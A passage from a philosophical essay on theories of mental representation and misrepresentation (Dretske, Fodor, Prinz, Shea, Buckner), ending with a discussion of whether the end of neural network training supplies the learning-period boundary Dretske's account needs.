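Dretske looked for that capacity in more complex creatures. Suppose that a bacterium had a temperature sensor as well as magnets, and that a single internal switch steered it in response to either one. Surface water is usually warmer, so swimming towards the cold also leads away from oxygen. Even in the best conditions, the switch's position indicates neither the direction of the magnetic field nor the temperature, because either the magnets or the sensor could have set it. In good conditions it does indicate where the oxygen-free water is, so Dretske took indicating this to be its function.

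A defender of modest functions could still say that the switch indicates a change in "the field or the temperature". Dretske answered by considering animals that can learn new cues. In classical conditioning, an animal that already responds to one stimulus learns to respond to another that has regularly accompanied it. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to respond to a bell that accompanied food.

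Suppose that at first only the sight of a mouse sets off R. Later the child learns to recognise squeaks, and then the sound of scratching behind the wall. The list of cues can keep growing without limit. Dretske argued that if R has had the same function all along, that function cannot be to indicate the items on the list, because the list has changed. But each cue was a sign of the same distant condition, the presence of a mouse. So R has the function of indicating mice, and the child makes a mistake when a squeaky toy sets it off.

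This is an attractive answer to the worry about modest functions, but it does not rule out shrews. Shrews also squeak and scratch, so each new cue the child learns may be a sign of either animal. "Mouse or shrew" then stays as constant as "mouse" does. Dretske's argument excludes the shapes and sounds that come between the animal and R, but it does not show that R represents mice rather than mice or shrews.

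Cummins makes this complaint as part of a broader one, that the appeal to functions is "completely idle". Dretske ruled out the modest descriptions because the state would not covary with the nearer stimuli even under optimal conditions. We can give this reason without mentioning functions. It relies on a rule that a state has the function of indicating something only if it would covary with that thing under optimal conditions. To say that R does not have the function of indicating shrews, we would then have to show that shrews would not set it off under optimal conditions, which brings back the problem of describing those conditions without assuming that R means "mouse".

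Cummins is right about this argument, although "completely idle" is too strong for the theory as a whole. Functions explain why a gauge can be wrong and a sunburn cannot, and why a token that indicates nothing can count as a failure. But they do not determine which content R has, so they leave the disjunction problem unsolved.

### Learners who learn only what is true

Slater argues that the appeal to conditioning fails even against the modest descriptions. Dretske needs two premises:

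1. If an animal can learn new cues, what its state indicates about the nearer stimuli is not constant over time.
2. If what a state indicates about something is not constant over time, the state cannot have the function of indicating it.

She points out that "not constant" could mean two things. If it means that the cue could change, the first premise is true, but the second is doubtful. An animal might have led a sheltered life in which a certain state only ever occurred in response to a bright light. It could have learned other cues but never encountered any. It is hard to see why this unused ability should stop the state from having the function of indicating the light. Dretske himself allowed the doorbell's meaning to depend on the habits of squirrels, which could also have been different.

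If "not constant" means instead that the cue has actually changed, the second premise is more plausible. But the first premise is then false, since an animal that can learn new cues may not have learned any. Dretske could accept this and limit his claim to animals whose cues have changed. The claim would no longer cover the sheltered animal, but children and most other learners have learned many cues for the same thing, so this part of her criticism does little to weaken his account.

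Slater's next point is more damaging. The distant condition stays constant only if each new cue really is a sign of it. Dretske guaranteed this by defining learning as a process in which the new cues are signs of the condition. Slater calls an animal that learns this way a Perfect Learner, because it can never learn a misleading cue.

Real animals, by contrast, become ill after eating something harmless and avoid its taste from then on. After being in pain, they attack a nearby object that did not cause it, and they go on avoiding a place or a sound long after the danger has gone. If a child can pick up misleading cues, the animals and objects that regularly set off R may not all be mice, and R may no longer indicate mice as well as it indicates the cues.

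Slater concludes that Dretske has shown only that error is logically possible, since the idea of a Perfect Learner whose state sometimes misfires involves no contradiction. But Dretske wanted to explain how creatures governed by the laws of nature can make mistakes, so his conditions have to fit creatures that could exist under those laws. A theory of error that works only for animals that learn without error has the same weakness Cummins found in the learning period. Dretske could reply that ordinary learners pick up mostly good cues, but he would then have to say how many bad ones a state can respond to before it loses its function.

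### Recruitment

In *Explaining Behavior* Dretske gave a fuller account of where functions come from. He wanted to show how a belief's content can explain what someone does. When a man goes to the kitchen because he thinks there is beer in the fridge, signals from his brain make his muscles contract, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace each step. The content of his belief may therefore seem unnecessary to explain what he does.

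Dretske replied that we can ask two questions about a movement. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a house where the garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The first question is why the door opened just now. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This is the triggering cause. The second question is why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or wired it up as a joke. This is the structuring cause, which explains why the system is arranged so that one event leads to the other.

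In living things, Dretske thought, learning can do what the owner did. He called the process recruitment. It works like this for a rat in a cage with a lever:

1. A light comes on, and the rat goes into an internal state, C, that indicates that the light is on. At this stage C does not affect what the rat does with the lever.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets some food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
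3. The food strengthens the link between C and the movement, M, of pressing the lever. In time, C regularly causes M.
4. Part of the explanation of this link is that C indicated the light. The food depended on the light, so a state that had nothing to do with the light would not have gained control of the lever.
5. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so it represents the light as being on.

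The light still triggers each press. What C indicated in the past is the structuring cause, because it explains why C leads to pressing the lever rather than something else. Dretske counted states like C as simple beliefs.

A recruited state can be wrong. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes a cat that, as a kitten, found food when she went to her dish after hearing food pour into it. The state that this sound triggers now makes her run to the dish. If the sound of pouring marbles triggers the same state, she runs to an empty dish, and the state has failed to perform its function.

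In Dretske's 1981 theory, a state had to control behaviour to count as a belief, but its content depended only on the information from which it arose. In his 1988 theory, the event that gives a state control of behaviour also gives it content. Reward, which had no official part in the earlier definition, now helps determine what the state means.

It is less clear that learning responds to indication as such. Slater cites experiments in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla gave two groups of rats a tone that was always accompanied by a shock, so the probability of a shock given the tone was 1. One group also got shocks without the tone. Those rats kept pressing a bar when they heard the tone, though they would have stopped if they had learned to fear it. So an animal does not always learn to use a perfect sign. Dretske could accept this and treat indication as only one requirement for recruitment.

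Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues against Dretske that C's content cannot explain why C came to cause M, because C acquires that content only when it has already come to cause M. C came to cause M because of what it indicated earlier, before it represented anything. One could reply that mentioning the content is a way of referring to that earlier fact, but Ludwig wonders why we would not then mention the fact directly.

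He also notes that a single belief can lead to very different behaviour. A woman who believes that someone has insulted her may do nothing, return the insult or plan revenge, depending on her other beliefs and desires, so there is no single movement that her belief was recruited to cause. These are serious objections to Dretske's account of why people act as they do, but they leave open whether recruitment could explain what simple states mean, and so whether it could do better than the learning period.

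### When recruitment takes place

Dretske wrote that C acquires "a genuine meaning, at the very moment when" what it indicates becomes relevant to explaining behaviour. This moment seems to be the boundary that Fodor said the 1981 account lacked. However, studies of learning in the nervous system suggest that there may be no such moment.

Lockery and Stich describe work on a sea slug, *Aplysia*, which draws in its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. The nerve cells that respond to this touch already connect to the cells that move the gill. When experimenters shock the slug's tail while one of these touch cells is active, that cell's connection grows stronger, but the connections of cells not paired with the shock do not. Learning here strengthens an existing link. Lockery and Stich argue that this doesn't matter to Dretske's theory, because what a cell indicates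 can explain why its link grew stronger just as well as it could explain a new link. That seems right, but gradual strengthening doesn't give a date when recruitment is complete.

The lack of a date for the end of learning is a smaller problem for the later theory than for the 1981 account. Suppose a child learns about mice as Clara did, by putting out cheese that only mice eat. R leads her to put out cheese one time in ten in week 2, five times in ten in week 6 and nine times in ten in week 12. In the early weeks, shrews and voles often set R off as well. On the 1981 account, R would have meant "mouse, shrew or vole" if her learning had ended early, and "mouse" if it had ended late. If R's content depends on the rewards instead, it is "mouse" whichever date is chosen, because only mice have ever eaten the cheese. The date affects only whether R means anything yet, and it is easier to accept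 that this could be vague in a beginner.

Rewards continue after a habit has formed, however. Suppose that three years later the child moves to a house where shrews eat the cheese too, and that their eating it helps to keep up her habit. If only the original rewards count, R still means "mouse", but Dretske needs a reason for ignoring the later ones and a point after which rewards stopped counting. If all the rewards count, R will at some stage come to mean "mouse or shrew". R will then be mistaken when a shrew sets it off in her first week there but correct when one does so five years later, and there will be no particular day on which this changed. Fodor's question about the end of the learning period therefore comes back for any learner whose rewards change.

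### What the rewards select

The move to rewards also seems to answer Fodor's objection about what the learner would have done. The learner with 400 lessons met no shrews, so all her rewards came from mice. If R's content depends on what actually strengthened its link with behaviour, R means "mouse", and the first shrew she meets causes a mistake.

But in Dretske's theory a reward alone does not give R its content. R has to be recruited because of what it indicates, and Fodor's objection was about what it indicates. The University of Houston notes illustrate this with imaginary animals called furms, which sting. A creature named Buster has learned to flee from them. Murms look just like furms but are harmless, and they would set off the same state in Buster. The state therefore indicated only "furm or murm", so Dretske cannot say that it was recruited because it indicated furms.

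Dretske's looser notion of a sign gives him some protection, because it allows a state to indicate something in an animal's natural habitat even if it would not do so elsewhere. In the same way, the doorbell indicates visitors only where animals leave it alone. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, tests this with one of Dretske's own examples. Monarch butterflies taste foul because of a substance they store from the plants they eat, and birds quickly learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but do not store the substance. A bird's state can indicate monarchs in a place with no viceroys, but where viceroys are common and the bird cannot tell the two apart by sight, the same state indicates only "monarch or viceroy".

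Stich then imagines one species of bird spread across a region. Viceroys are common at one end, become rarer towards the other and are absent there. At some point between the two ends, the birds' state stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating "monarch", but Stich sees no principled way to say where. When a bird in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, nothing determines whether it has made a mistake. Dretske already needed a boundary in time between learning and use, and he now also needs one in space around the animal's habitat. Even if he could draw the spatial boundary, R would still mean "mouse or shrew" in any child who, like the girl on the mainland, grew up near shrews.

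The other solution is to rely less on indication and more on the reward. Lockery and Stich think this makes the content too narrow. Suppose that a bird has eaten several foul-tasting monarchs and one harmless one. Only the foul-tasting ones taught it anything, so by Dretske's reasoning its state should mean "foul-tasting monarch", and the bird is mistaken when it avoids a harmless one. Or suppose that the rat's lever delivers food only some of the times the light is on. The rat's state would then represent only the flashes that go with food. Lockery and Stich object that the rat has learned about the light, which is why it keeps pressing when no food comes. In the mouse example, R would mean something like "mouse that is hungry for cheese".

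They get this result by treating indication as strong correlation. On a strict reading, the bird's state never indicated foul-tasting monarchs, because a harmless monarch would also trigger it, so Dretske could reject that content. But on that reading the state also doesn't indicate monarchs wherever there are viceroys, so its content has to include the look-alikes. On a looser reading, he needs some other reason not to narrow the content to the cases that brought a reward. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* finds a similar, persistent tension in theories that base content on an animal's past, between giving states definite contents and allowing them to be wrong.

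Dretske's account also has trouble when a state indicates several things at once. Stich describes a laboratory where the experimenter closes a switch, which turns on the light in the rat's cage and also closes a second switch that connects the lever to the food. After training, the rat's state indicates that the light is on. It indicates equally well that the first switch is closed, that the second is closed, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Each of these also helps to explain why pressing the lever was rewarded, and the second switch arguably explains it better than the light does. Most people would say that the state represents the light, but Dretske relied on an intuitive idea of function, and Stich's own intuitions did not settle which condition the state had the function of indicating.

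Richardson thinks that Dretske's reply to Stich was inadequate but that a more careful analysis of functions can solve the puzzle. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining reliable correlation with function fails, though he thinks that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

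## Later theories that drop or keep the learner's history

Dretske explained what R means by the learner's past, first by her lessons and later by her rewards. Fodor rejected this approach, and in his 1987 book he proposed that content depends on R's present connections with the world. Other philosophers still appeal to the past, though usually to a different part of it than Dretske did. We can test these theories against Fodor's two objections by asking whether they need a date at which content becomes fixed, and whether animals that the learner never met can affect what R means.

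### Asymmetric dependence

Shrews set R off because they look like mice, so if mice did not set R off, shrews would not do so either. The reverse doesn't seem to hold. A child who learned to tell the two apart would stop responding to shrews and go on responding to mice. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his theory, R means "mouse" if:

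1. It is a law that mice cause R.
2. Anything else that causes R does so only because mice do, while mice would cause R even if the other things did not.
3. This dependence holds now, however the learner came to have R.

Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* lists two further conditions from Fodor's 1990 version. Mice must actually have caused some tokens of R, and something other than mice must have caused others. Fodor held that all these conditions together are enough to give R its content, but left open whether a state could get content in some other way.

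The theory gives the right answer about shrews. If mice stopped setting R off, shrews would stop too, so it would no longer be a law that mice or shrews cause R. But that law could also fail because only shrews stopped setting R off, and mice would still do so. The law that mice cause R is therefore the basic one. The same reasoning applies to thoughts that involve no error. The question "What animal steals cheese?" can set R off, but only because mice can.

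Concepts can still be disjunctive. If neither of Ben's responses, to mice or to shrews, depends on the other, his R means "mouse or shrew". Dretske could distinguish Ben from Anna by Ben's lessons alone, but this theory requires a difference between them today. For example, Anna would lose her response to shrews if she lost her response to mice, and Ben would not.

### Why the dependence has to hold now

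Without the third condition, the theory would assign content wrongly on the basis of a thing's past. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food. If past dependence were enough, their salivation would mean "food", although salivating is not a thought and cannot be false. But once a dog has learned the response, the bell may keep producing it for a while even if food no longer does.

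Suppose a child learns to respond to mice entirely by practising on shrews. Her response to mice would never have developed without her response to shrews, so if past dependence determined meaning, R would mean "shrew". Fodor asks instead what would happen today if one of the two connections broke.

This removes the need for a date when learning ends. The shrew in the hallway in week 13 causes a mistake if, that evening, shrews set R off only because mice do. A vole in week 4 can cause a mistake for the same reason, so a child can have false beliefs while she is still learning. Animals she has never met don't create a problem for the theory, as long as any effect they would have on R depends on the effect of mice.

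### Cummins's objection to the counterfactuals

Whether the dependence runs only one way is less clear than it looks. In *Covariance II*, Cummins points out that R responds to a mouse because of how the mouse looks, and to a shrew because a shrew has the same mousy look. Fodor needs the first of these claims to be true and the second to be false:

- If mice did not set off R, shrews would not.
- If shrews did not set off R, mice would not.

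Suppose the mousy look no longer produces R. Then neither animal sets R off, and both claims are true. Suppose instead that the look still produces R, but one of the animals no longer has it. If a disease changed the appearance of mice, shrews would still set R off, so the first claim is false. If the child learned more about shrews and they stopped looking mousy to her, mice would still set R off, so the second claim is false. Fodor gets the combination he needs only by breaking the connection between the look and R when he considers mice, and the connection between shrews and the look when he considers shrews.

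Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to someone who simply accepts this mixed rule. He complains that a theory with such a rule no longer explains why R means "mouse", even if it always gives the right result.

Fodor could look for a single rule, such as imagining changes only in the learner. To stop shrews setting R off, we imagine that she learns to tell the two animals apart and keeps R for mice. But we could stop mice setting R off in the same way, by imagining that she keeps R for shrews. We find the first change more natural because we already think that R means "mouse". The mixed rule therefore has a worse problem than untidiness, because we seem to choose it on the basis of the content that the theory should explain.

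In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam makes a similar complaint about words. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". Fodor has to deny that if pretenders stopped having this effect, real soldiers would stop having it too. But pretenders would stop only if people could spot them infallibly, which is very far from how things are. Putnam suggests that a smaller change would be for "soldier" to mean something else, in which case real soldiers would not cause people to say it either. Asked what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", he would reply, "What situation do you have in mind?" A naturalist cannot answer that it is one in which the word refers to something else.

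Several critics have asked why there should be any such dependence among the causes of a brain state. Fodor cannot use the obvious explanation, that R means "mouse" and the learner mistakes shrews for mice, because it assumes the content his theory is supposed to explain. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, describes the theory as requiring an independent "semantic relation" between a symbol and the things it represents before other things can cause the symbol. If the theory did require this, it would make the same assumption.

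Some causes of R probably don't depend on mice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a well-placed microelectrode could set off almost any brain state, regardless of what else causes it. Nearly every state, including R, would then fail the second condition.

Fodor's reply to Ned Block does not help here. Block imagined a world in which trees, not cows, cause people to produce the string of letters "cow". Fodor answered that this world differs from ours in two separate ways, because cows have lost their effect and trees have gained one. A world in which cows have only lost their effect is closer to ours, and only the closest worlds count. But electrodes can already stimulate neurons, so nobody has to imagine them gaining that power. Mariano similarly answers Fodor that independent causes already exist. For example, a person may think of the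 letters on seeing a tree because she remembers a tree with "cow" carved on its bark.

The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once couldn't distinguish them and called both "jade". If either mineral had stopped causing the thought of jade, the other would have stopped too. Because this dependence is mutual, the thought doesn't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite" under Fodor's conditions. It doesn't even mean "jade", because the law about jade depends on the laws about the two minerals as much as they depend on it. Cummins thinks some people may be in this position with mice and shrews, since finding out about shrews might only make them unsure about both.

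Broomhilda, who learned to catch mice by practising on shrews, is an even harder case. She would not have practised if her tribe had not needed mice, and she would not respond to mice if she had not practised on shrews. Cummins thinks her state means "mouse" even though neither connection is more basic. Fodor's 1990 conditions do not apply to her, because no mouse has ever set off her state, so they avoid giving it the wrong meaning but do not give it the right one.

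### Counting every encounter

A learner's actual encounters can matter even without a separate learning period. Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members have caused it at the highest rate when encountered. Suppose a child has met 100 mice, 95 of which caused the mental term R, and 200 shrews, 10 of which did. The rates are 95% and 5%, so R means "mouse". R cannot mean "mouse or shrew" because that is not a natural kind.

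Rupert needs no date for the end of learning, because the learner's whole record counts. He can also ignore anything she never met, such as an electrode in her brain. But because the theory compares rates, a few encounters can have a large effect. Suppose the child has met only one shrew, and it set R off. The rate for shrews is then 100%, which is higher than the rate for mice, so R means "shrew" until she meets one that does not set R off. Rupert could ignore any kind she has met only a few times, but he would then have to say how many encounters are enough.

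### Prinz's incipient causes

Jesse Prinz kept one event from the learner's past, the one in which the concept formed. As Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, explains, Prinz set out to combine Fodor's theory with Dretske's. On his view, a concept refers to Xs if:

1. An X was its incipient cause, which means the first thing to cause it and so the origin of the concept.
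2. Xs cause tokens of it in all the possible situations close to the actual one in which the person has the concept.

Suppose R formed when the child met a mouse in the kitchen. Shrews might satisfy the second condition, but no shrew caused R to form, so R means "mouse". This account handles the learner who had 400 lessons and never met a shrew. It also allows for mistakes during learning, because any later token can be false. Prinz's account still needs a date, but at the beginning of learning instead of the end. That date may be easier to find, though if a brain state takes weeks to form, it is unclear which animal caused it first.

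Artiga argues that too many descriptions satisfy the two conditions. The mouse in the kitchen was also a rodent, an animal and a mouse-looking thing. Each of these descriptions satisfies the first condition, and since mice are all of these things, each seems to satisfy the second. Prinz added tests to separate kinds from appearances. If mice would still have caused R had they looked different, R is a concept of a kind and not of an appearance. But "mouse", "rodent" and "animal" all name kinds, so the tests do not determine which of them R represents.

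Artiga considers a more general test on Prinz's behalf. To decide whether R means "mouse" or "rodent", we could imagine nearby situations in which the rodents are not mice, and ask whether they still cause R. But people make mistakes in those situations too. Some voles would cause R even if R meant "mouse", so the test cannot exclude "rodent".

Dretske's rule, which picks the most specific information, would not help Prinz either. If the first mouse was brown, "brown mouse" satisfies both conditions and is more specific than "mouse". Dretske could exclude "brown mouse" because his learner saw mice of several colours and responded to them all. Prinz shortens the learning period to a single event, which contains no such variety, so he loses the evidence that ruled out contents narrower than "mouse".

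Which animal Ben meets first can also be a matter of luck. If he met a shrew before a mouse, his R would mean "shrew", although he has always used it for both. Artiga thinks such a concept should have a disjunctive content. Prinz could count "mouse or shrew" as an incipient cause, but then he would have no reason to exclude "H₂O or XYZ" from the content of "water".

*Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (Artiga 2012) also raises a problem for the second condition. It imagines a man who lost some of his sight in a freak accident as a child and cannot tell oranges from tangerines. He uses one concept for both, and the first thing that caused it happened to be an orange. In nearby situations he never had the accident, so he uses the concept only for oranges. Prinz's conditions therefore give the concept the content "orange", but the concept he actually has seems to mean "orange or tangerine".

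The problem about dates returns when a concept changes its meaning. Suppose John formed a concept because of an alligator, but has since met only crocodiles and become an expert on them. It seems odd to say that he has been wrong about every crocodile. Prinz could say that at some point John acquired a new concept, which a crocodile caused. But if the first crocodile started the new concept, nobody would ever misapply an old one. If it took 56 crocodiles, as Artiga supposes, then John was wrong about the 55th and right about the 56th, though nothing else distinguishes the two. A gradual change would be more plausible, but it would have no incipient cause.

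Prinz also considered accepting that John's concept still refers to alligators, and compared concepts to tools. A fly swatter remains a fly swatter even if its owner uses it only as a paperweight. Artiga answers that it is a fly swatter because its maker intended it to be one, and a naturalist cannot appeal to intentions. The swatter can also be a paperweight, whereas on Prinz's theory John's concept cannot also be about crocodiles. This reply seems right, since the maker's intention is the reason the swatter's past matters.

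### Functions that learning stabilises

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains content through what he calls task functions, using the fact that feedback can keep shaping a response long after the response first appears. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across varied inputs and circumstances, and if the outcome's past effects help explain why the system still produces it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival can each stabilise an outcome in this way. An internal state represents a condition when its correlation with that condition helps, in the right way, to explain how the system achieves the outcome.

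Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line to a charging point. One register, r, varies with the machine's position. Another, t, holds a target value. The machine subtracts r from t to get δ, which drives its wheels. Suppose the charger is at position 10 and the machine is at 3. Then t is 10, r is 3 and δ is 7, so the machine moves forward until r is 10 and δ is 0. If something pushes it past the charger to 12, δ becomes −2 and it moves back.

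The machine can also learn. Suppose t changes at random until the machine reaches the charger, and recharging then fixes t at its current value. From then on, reaching the charger is a function the machine has acquired by learning. If noise later makes r read 2 too high, the machine stops at position 8 and fails to recharge. We can explain the failure by saying r misrepresented the machine's position.

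This machine has something like Fodor's whistle, because recharging fixes t at a definite moment. Shea thinks that in animals, learning builds up functions gradually. If a child's clapping makes a parent smile, she will clap more often, and making the parent smile becomes a function of her clapping. Stabilisation comes in degrees, so we don't need to say on which day this happened.

Shea illustrates this with two monkeys created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first neither is getting anything wrong, because neither has a past. After a while, eating grapes has helped the first monkey survive and has reinforced the way it reaches, while reaching to the right has done nothing for the other. The first monkey's behaviour now has a function that it can fail to perform. Many people find it hard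 to accept that the monkey represents nothing when it first appears, and Shea acknowledges this drawback. But the monkey soon acquires content by interacting with its surroundings, without needing any ancestors.

Shea's theory seems to give the right answer about Clara. Putting out cheese became a habit because mice ate it, and R's correlation with mice explains how she fed them. The correlation does not have to be perfect, so the theory allows for early mistakes. Shrews that she never met did not help stabilise the habit, so how they would have affected R does not matter. If her rewards later change, the content of R can change gradually with them.

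A teacher's approval is less helpful. If smiles stabilise what a child does, then the theory has to explain how the child earns them, and the best explanation might be that the child's internal state correlates with animals the teacher takes for mice. Shea also limits his theory to states such as those that control a moving limb, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. The theory shows how learning could give some internal states their content without a final lesson, but the child's belief about the shrew may need a different account.

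Some philosophers doubt that learning gives states functions. In *Learning and Selection* (2008), Justine Kingsbury replies to David Papineau's suggestion that learning gives states functions because it is a kind of selection. She takes selection to require repeated cycles in which things vary, interact with their surroundings and produce copies of themselves at different rates. When waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach, the harder ones last longer, but their hardness has no function because rocks have no descendants. A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food may go through something like selection, since the rewarded pecks lead to more pecks. Kingsbury thinks much human learning is different. Infants can distinguish colours at four months, long before anyone can correct them, and children learn most words without needing correction.

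Shea can answer the rock example, because a rock does not robustly produce any outcome from varied inputs. Kingsbury's point about children is harder to answer. If a child can learn what mice are with little reward or correction from others, then neither a teacher's approval nor a reward such as a raisin explains what her state means.

### Looking ahead instead of back

The theories so far give these answers to the two questions:

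| Theory | Does it need a date? | Do unmet animals affect what R means? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | Yes, the end of learning | Yes, if they would have set R off |
| Fodor | No, only present connections matter | No, if their effect depends on that of mice |
| Rupert | No, the whole record counts | No |
| Prinz | Yes, the moment R formed | Yes, if "mouse-looking thing" counts as its cause |
| Shea | No, functions build up gradually | No, because they gave no feedback |

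Buckner looks to the learner's future instead of her past, citing studies of experts, who keep getting better at recognising things for decades. On this theory, a state's content is whatever the state is likely to indicate better as the learner corrects her own errors, if what it indicates changes at all.

The correction does not need a teacher. Suppose someone mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience, she expects it to quack and have feathers. When she finds that it is silent and featherless, she can tell that something has gone wrong, and she may rely less on shape next time. She does not need to know in advance what ducks are or where her learning will lead, because she only compares what she expected with what she found.

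This gives an attractive account of the child in week 8, when both mice and shrews set R off. She expects the animal to eat her cheese, but shrews leave it. If such surprises are likely to make R respond only to mice, then R already means "mouse", and she is wrong about the shrews. On Dretske's account, R could not have meant "mouse" until week 12. Here it means "mouse" even if the change never happens, because its content depends on what her present way of learning makes likely.

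The theory doesn't need a date when learning ends, but it depends on the learner's surroundings. If the local shrews also ate cheese and did nothing else to surprise her, R would probably not change and would go on meaning "mouse or shrew". We then have to decide which surroundings count, as with Stich's birds and butterflies. Rosa Cao makes a related proposal that a trait's function is what selection favours it doing now, regardless of what selection favoured in the past. She extends this proposal to learning. Because the pressure at any moment depends on the environment, her proposal also has to specify which surroundings count instead of when learning ends.

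Buckner's definition also requires that the learner's error correction work properly. A child with a brain injury might become steadily worse at telling mice from shrews, but R would not mean "mouse or shrew" just because the child was increasingly applying it to both. Buckner could explain proper functioning in terms of what the learning system evolved by natural selection to do. The content of R would then still depend on history, but on the history of the species rather than the child's own learning.

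## Training and deployment in AI models

Engineers can stop an artificial neural network from changing at any time, which nobody can do with a child's brain. They usually leave the network unchanged once they have trained it and put it to use, so its training looks like a learning period with a definite end. If such networks can have states with content, perhaps this end is the boundary that Dretske could not find in children.

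### How a network learns

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that determines how much one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights. Deployment is the use of the network afterwards, normally with the weights fixed.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes how AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, was trained. For each image, AlexNet assigns a probability to every category. The training program then supplies the correct label and changes the weights slightly to make the network more likely to rank that label highest. After many images, one pattern of activity in the network might correlate with pictures of pandas and lead it to answer "panda".

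Butlin argues that AlexNet meets the conditions in Dretske's later theory. A pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, the network learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin uses the example to criticise Dretske's account of action, because AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent. But Dretske thought that a state recruited in this way also represents something, so by the same reasoning AlexNet has a state that represents pandas. Dretske might have resisted this conclusion. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. AlexNet looks like a counterexample, since people designed its learning procedure but not its response to pandas.

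In terms of the 1981 account, the training images correspond to the child's lessons, the labels to her teacher's corrections, and a pattern of activity to R. The learning period ends with the last change to the weights, and the network can make mistakes in any later use.

Philosophers have come close to drawing this parallel. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss language models, which learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Developers often train these models further on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, partly by how truthful they are, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they ranked highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements. If it produces a false one after training, it fails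 to perform that function and so misrepresents.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) draws on theories that combine information with function, as Dretske's later theory did. It requires that a state stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies Dretske's learning period as the step at which his account runs into difficulty. It argues that a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has the right causal organisation. None of these works offers the last change to a network's weights as an answer to Fodor's question about when learning ends.

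Image classifiers fit the 1981 account better than language models do. Dretske's teacher takes care that each signal carries the information the child is meant to learn, whereas the text that trains a language model includes mistakes, lies and fiction. The sentence "There is a mouse in the kitchen" often appears in fiction, so by Dretske's definition it carries no information about mice. Coelho Mollo and Millière need only a looser connection, in which patterns in what people write depend indirectly on the world. They compare a language model to someone who has never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what other people have said.

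### The last weight update

Suppose engineers train a network to label photographs of animals, and let R be the pattern of activity that leads it to answer "mouse". Training takes 120,000 updates, each of which changes the weights slightly, and the engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. At update 40,000, R responds to mice, shrews and voles. At 80,000, it responds to mice and shrews, and at 120,000, only to mice when the photographs are clear. The engineers then fix the weights and release the network. A week later, a blurred photograph of a shrew triggers R.

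The network's training resembles the example of the child's thirteen weeks of lessons, except that the child was still changing in week 13. The network stopped changing at update 120,000, and the computer recorded the time to the second. Fodor's objection relied on the claim that whatever shapes R during lessons goes on shaping it afterwards, which is false for this network.

Real systems are more complicated, partly because developers train them in stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several stages in the training of Claude, a family of language models made by Anthropic. A model first learns from a large body of text. It may then learn from documents written for training, from examples of conversations, and finally from rewards for its responses. Each stage has its own last update. If a state forms during the first stage and later stages barely affect it,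 the end of the last stage may be irrelevant to what the state means.

Developers can also resume training after release. In many of their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues further trained Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which were already finished models. Developers can even train one copy of a network and leave another unchanged, which is impossible with a child. Suppose the engineers fix the weights of the animal network on Friday. On Saturday, someone shows the same shrew to the network and to a copy of it, and R occurs in both. On Monday, the engineers begin to train only the copy on more photographs.

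On Saturday the two networks have the same weights and the same past. If learning ended on Friday for the original but only paused for the copy, then R has its final content in the original but not in the copy. That difference depends on Monday's training, which has not happened yet and which the engineers could still cancel. It would be better to say that both networks finished learning on Friday and that the copy began a new learning period on Monday. But then a learning period ends whenever training stops, even for a short break.

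A model can also learn while its weights stay the same. If a user puts a few worked examples into a prompt, the model can often continue the pattern. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment that gave language models some colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them. The largest model, GPT-3, then did well at producing codes for colours outside the examples. They count this as real learning and cite evidence that it works much like a series of weight updates, although the model retains nothing it learns this way afterwards.

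Suppose a user gives a model four descriptions of shrews, each labelled "mouse", and then a fifth with no label. If the model answers "mouse", it has made a mistake by the standard of its training but not by that of the prompt. A long conversation may mix examples, corrections and questions, so the end of this short learning period can be as hard to identify as it was for the child.

Developers also do not always fix the weights after training. Butlin writes only that engineers sometimes train a system to a certain level of performance and then run it without further learning. A system that updated its weights with every use would be in the same position as the child, and Fodor's objection would apply to it unchanged.

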